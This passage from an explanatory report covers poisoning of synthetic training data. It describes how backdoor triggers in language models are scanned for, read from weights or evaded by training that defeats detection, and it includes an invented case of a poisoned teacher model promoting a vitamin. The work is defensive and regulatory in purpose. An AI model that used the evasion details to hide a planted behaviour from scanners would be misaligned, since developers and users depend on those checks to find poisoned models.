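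For each task, they estimated the trait's component from the other nine tasks and removed some or all of it from the student's parameters. In every task where they measured performance, some amount of removal eliminated the preference without harming the student's performance. They did not measure performance on code.

A developer who doesn't know the trait can discover it by changing the parameters much further along the same line. Past a certain point, the student started mentioning its animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Even larger changes produced nonsense. This is somewhat surprising, because removing more than the whole component reverses its direction. The theory predicts that the component grows, but not that the student would still seem to prefer the animal after the reversal.

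The method always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, so someone has to inspect the results. The experiments covered one model, fine-tuned with small LoRA add-ons, and traits that came from the same system prompt in every task. Egan and colleagues have not tried it on backdoors, which would be hard to find because a backdoor affects only some of what the teacher writes. The developer also needs access to the teacher, or at least to several different datasets it generated.

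In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) describe a "weight lens" that can identify a learned trait using only one trained model. They studied models that handle both text and images, and found that a preference learned from number lists also changed the pictures an image generator produced. The weight lens identified the trait of nearly every student model from its parameters, including traits that never showed in the pictures.

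### Scanning a model for backdoors

A backdoor scanner tries to find a trigger without knowing what it is. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The model often repeats examples from its training, including poisoned ones.
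2. It searches this text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction. While processing the question, the model tends to pay little attention to a real trigger, as if it handled the two separately. A real trigger also tends to make the model unusually certain of its next words and give a very different answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sets off abnormal behaviour.

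The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed hateful sentence. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that inserts security holes into code. For four types of model, the researchers compared it with the BAIT and ICLScan scanners on the fixed-sentence backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

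| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates cannot come from exactly 6 or 12 models (43% looks like three out of seven), so it may have been tested on a slightly different set. ICLScan also required knowledge of the planted behaviour, while Microsoft's scanner could find candidate triggers without it. The Microsoft scanner's last step depends on the behaviour to some extent, because it used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that slants opinions would probably need a new score.

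All the poisoned models had at most 14 billion parameters and had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, or backdoors trained to respond only to the exact trigger. A student model that inherited a backdoor through a teacher's probabilities might also be harder to scan, because it may never have been trained on a poisoned example that it could repeat.

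Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless texts, rather than relying on memorised examples. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something similar in meaning. In a LessWrong discussion, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, one commenter agrees that the method catches most hidden behaviours but says it also flags many other prompts. The commenter adds that these are often close to the trigger, which could still help an investigator.

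Another approach reads the trigger from the parameters without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a method that ranked one of the trigger's tokens above every other token in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. These backdoors were in small models, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and GPT-2-medium. The method failed on eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each of these models, but other tokens scored higher in other parts.

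Triggers defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028, are the hardest to recover. A prompt can give such a sign in countless ways. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues report that they could recover such triggers in toy models if they already knew the planted behaviour, but that their methods failed in more realistic settings.

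## Records of origin and legal duties

A developer who finds poison in a teacher model must then work out which datasets the teacher generated and which models trained on them. Searching the text is unreliable because tests for poison miss much of it. A provenance record is more dependable if the developer writes it while generating the data. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to publish a small part of this information, and US security agencies advise them to keep far more of it.

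### What a useful record contains

For each synthetic dataset, a developer would want to record at least the following.

| Entry | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Teacher model, its exact version and its base model | Finding every dataset that a faulty teacher wrote, and checking whether a student shares its base |
| Prompts, including any system prompt | Finding the answers where a planted behaviour could have appeared, and generating replacements |
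| Seed data, such as the web pages the teacher rewrote | Tracing a false claim back to its source |
| Temperature and other settings | Explaining a loss of variety |
| Filters, and what they removed | Checking whether a filter discarded rare cases along with defects |
| Date | Telling whether the data came before or after a change to the teacher |
| Cryptographic hash | Recognising an exact copy and detecting changes |
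| Models trained on the dataset | Deciding which models to test or retrain |

The system prompt is easy to overlook, but in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a record of it would have revealed the teacher's preference for owls.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code, so a company that downloads a dataset can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the published hash was calculated. A dataset that was poisoned before then will still pass. Storing a hash for each example also helps, because a single hash for the whole dataset can't verify a partial copy. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the 250 million mathematics problems behind the K2-Horizon models would take up about 8 gigabytes.

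*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends keeping provenance records in a signed, append-only database. People can add entries to such a database but cannot change or delete old ones, and a digital signature shows who made each entry. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

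### An invented incident

Suppose a company updates its teacher model in March with extra training data from a contractor. The data contains hidden recommendations for Velmora, the invented vitamin pill. By June, the teacher has generated three datasets.

| Dataset | Teacher version | Content | Examples | Student trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (before the update) | Rewritten web pages | 2,000,000 | X |
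| B | 2 (after the update) | Answers to health questions | 300,000 | Y |
| C | 2 (after the update) | Programming tasks | 500,000 | Z |

A customer then complains that model Y keeps recommending Velmora. The company tests the teacher and finds that version 2 gives the planted answer to 80% of questions about tiredness.

The record shows that the contractor's data did not affect dataset A or model X, because version 1 never trained on it. In dataset B, a tenth of the prompts concern tiredness, so about 24,000 of its answers are probably poisoned (300,000 × 0.1 × 0.8). Discarding the whole dataset would be safer than deleting only the 30,000 answers about tiredness, because in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, some poison spread into answers on unrelated subjects. The company kept the prompts, so it can use version 1 to answer them again.

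Dataset C is harder to judge. It contains no health questions, and a search for "Velmora" finds nothing, but teacher models have passed on preferences through computer code to student models built on the same base model. If the record shows that model Z shares the teacher's base model, the company should replace dataset C as well. If not, testing Z is probably enough.

Deleting examples from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from them, so the company also has to retrain model Y. If it used dataset B only for fine-tuning, it can retrain on clean data from a copy saved before that stage. If dataset B was part of pretraining, the company would have to repeat pretraining, which is the most expensive stage.

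Without a record, the company would have 2.8 million examples of uncertain origin and three models that might be poisoned. It did have a record, but it still learned of the poison only because a customer complained.

### Watermarks and content credentials

Text from the open web comes without provenance records, but a mark in the text itself could show that a model wrote it.

In one common watermark design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at every token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured half. In ordinary text that share is about 50%. The table shows invented results for a model that raises the share to 70%.

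| Text | Tokens | From the favoured half | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| Comment | 50 | 35 | 2.8 |
| The same article after heavy rewriting | 200 | 108 | 1.1 |

If the developer sets the threshold at four standard deviations, which human text would cross about once in 30,000 times, the test catches only the original article. It misses the comment because the comment is too short, and it misses the rewritten article because only a fifth of the tokens still follow the pattern, which lowers the share to 54%.

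A weak mark is still detectable in more text. At 54%, about 2,500 tokens reach the threshold on average. A developer could therefore test a whole dataset from one supplier, even if someone had rewritten it, but not single web pages by unknown authors.

Lack of adoption is a bigger obstacle to watermarking than editing is. A developer would need a key or a detection service from every company whose models generate text for the web, and anyone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out. The operators of the CopyCop propaganda sites probably ran such a model. A filter based on watermarks would therefore tend to remove machine-made text only from people who follow the rules. It also cannot distinguish poisoned text from harmless text. It may be most useful for helping to protect a reserve of human writing against collapse.

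Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a file. They can record who made the file, with what tools, and how it was edited. The NSA guidance recommends them for tracking the origin of media and other data, but notes that they cannot show whether the content is true. Text loses them easily, because copying a paragraph to another page leaves the metadata behind. A missing credential is weak evidence that a machine wrote the text, since most human writing has none either.

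The EU's AI Act may increase the amount of marked text. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output, including text, images and sound, in a machine-readable format as far as this is technically feasible. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty does not stop others from removing the marks.

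### What the law requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
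|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Control data quality and bias (Article 10) and protect against data poisoning (Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Article 10 requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must document where the data came from and examine it for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", that is, where a model's output becomes training data.

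Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against attacks on the training data or on "pre-trained components used in training". Neither article prescribes a test. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

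The training-data summary has a section on synthetic data. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, but need only describe other models. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

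Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation of their training data. It covers generative systems released to Californians since 2022, with a few exceptions, such as systems made only for national defence. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists 12 items for this documentation. The last is whether the developer "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation", though the developer need not explain why.

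The California law defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. Rewriting a web page clearly fits, but it is less clear whether the definition covers a teacher model's answers to a list of questions.

AB 2013 sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court. A judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force.

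### What the agencies advise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy called *Adversarial Machine Learning* in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. It gives companies and regulators common terms for attacks, which it sorts by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of development. It covers data poisoning, backdoors and tampering with models from outside suppliers, along with possible defences.

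The NSA guidance is also advice, but it is more practical and is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and federal agencies. One of its examples is an attack on image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. When a site's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy it and replace the images. The agencies estimate that poisoning a dataset this way often costs about $1,000 and sometimes as little as $60. If the dataset's compilers published a hash of every image, later users could detect the replacements and discard them.

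Hashes can't protect a web crawl this way, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between websites instead, for example by trusting an image caption only if it appears on many of them. This works against an attacker with a few sites, but the Pravda network probably has enough sites to pass the check by itself.

Some of the agencies' advice is weaker. They recommend adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poison, provided there are few poisoned examples, but this made little difference in experiments by Souly and colleagues. They also say that a gradual change in a deployed system's performance suggests ordinary drift, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. But a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

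### Testing the rules against the earlier cases

None of these texts would reliably have exposed all three of the problems in the table.

| | Poisoned teacher | Hidden trait | Shrinking share of rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Articles 10 and 15 | Possibly, in high-risk systems | Unlikely | Probably, if they matter to the system's purpose |
| EU training-data summary | No, but it can help to trace one | No, but it can show whether the risk is high | No |
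| California's AB 2013 | No | No | No |
| NIST taxonomy | It describes similar attacks | No | No, because there is no attacker |
| NSA guidance | Only if someone already knows of the poison, or tests find it | Unlikely | Possibly, through audits of the data |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which uses the EU's template, lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. If someone found that GPT-5.5 was poisoned, outsiders would know that its output had gone into the newer model. They could also use the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) to trace the data's origins back another step.

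However, OpenAI does not name the "specialized internal and third-party models" it also used, or give the prompts, generation dates or amounts for the synthetic data. The K2 Team voluntarily disclosed more. If its teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, turned out to be poisoned, readers of the team's report would know to examine 259 million programming tasks.

OpenAI also states in the summary that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This makes it less likely that the model picked up hidden traits from its named teachers through subliminal learning, but does not rule it out, because similar base models can also pass on traits. The summary has no field for reporting tests for such traits or for poisoning.

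No one could use it to detect a loss of rare cases either, because providers only choose among three broad ranges for the total amount of text. OpenAI ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens". A provider could tick the same box whether 5% or 60% of its training text was synthetic.

Disclosures under California's law reveal less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* contains the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) uses the phrase "synthetic distilled data", which at least indicates that a teacher model was involved. Neither description would help someone trace a poisoned teacher model.

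Articles 10 and 15 could achieve more once they apply, because they require providers to act on problems as well as disclose information. A provider of hiring software would have to check whether its data represented different groups adequately. Counting the members of each group would not be enough, as Andrey and colleagues showed with synthetic census records. The Digital Omnibus may make better checks easier because it widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

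The stories by Cho and colleagues would probably pass an examination of the data, because safety filters flagged very few of them. Testing the finished system for bias would be more likely to reveal the problem. Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers systems that keep learning after release, so it also seems to leave out the usual form of model collapse, which occurs across a series of separately trained models.

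The NSA guidance advises buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from "known compromised data". A supplier could honestly certify a poisoned teacher model if nobody had discovered the poison. The guidance is more useful once poisoning has been discovered, because it also advises organisations to track which training data went into successive models.

### Cost, trade secrets and false records

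The cost of documenting origins is a serious objection for old web data. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warns that developers will struggle to document models that have changed over time or that learned from scraped data of unclear origin. The objection is weaker for new synthetic data, because the program that prompts the teacher model already has the model's name, the prompts and the settings, and can save them automatically.

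Developers also fear losing trade secrets. In a court filing quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI argued that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how xAI builds its models. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The disclosures so far support California, since Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified any specific datasets.

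AI researchers and two non-profit groups supported the law in a brief to the appeals court. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, because undisclosed data can contain illegal material or answers to the tests used to evaluate the model.

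Confidential disclosure is a possible compromise. A list of prompts and filters could be valuable to a competitor, but a regulator or auditor can inspect it without publishing it. The AI Act already requires providers of most general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including the "type and provenance of data". The office could learn much more from this documentation than from the public summary, if it requests the documentation and has the staff to check it.

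Records can also be false. A signature proves who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. A supplier can name a reputable teacher model when it used a cheaper or poisoned one. The signature still makes it harder for the supplier to deny responsibility later.

Buyers can also check some claims themselves by giving the named teacher a sample of the recorded prompts and comparing its answers with the dataset. If they can see the probabilities the teacher assigns to text, they can also test whether the dataset's text is about as probable as the teacher's own writing usually is. These checks can reveal that a supplier named the wrong teacher, but not that a correctly named teacher is poisoned, which the supplier may not know either.
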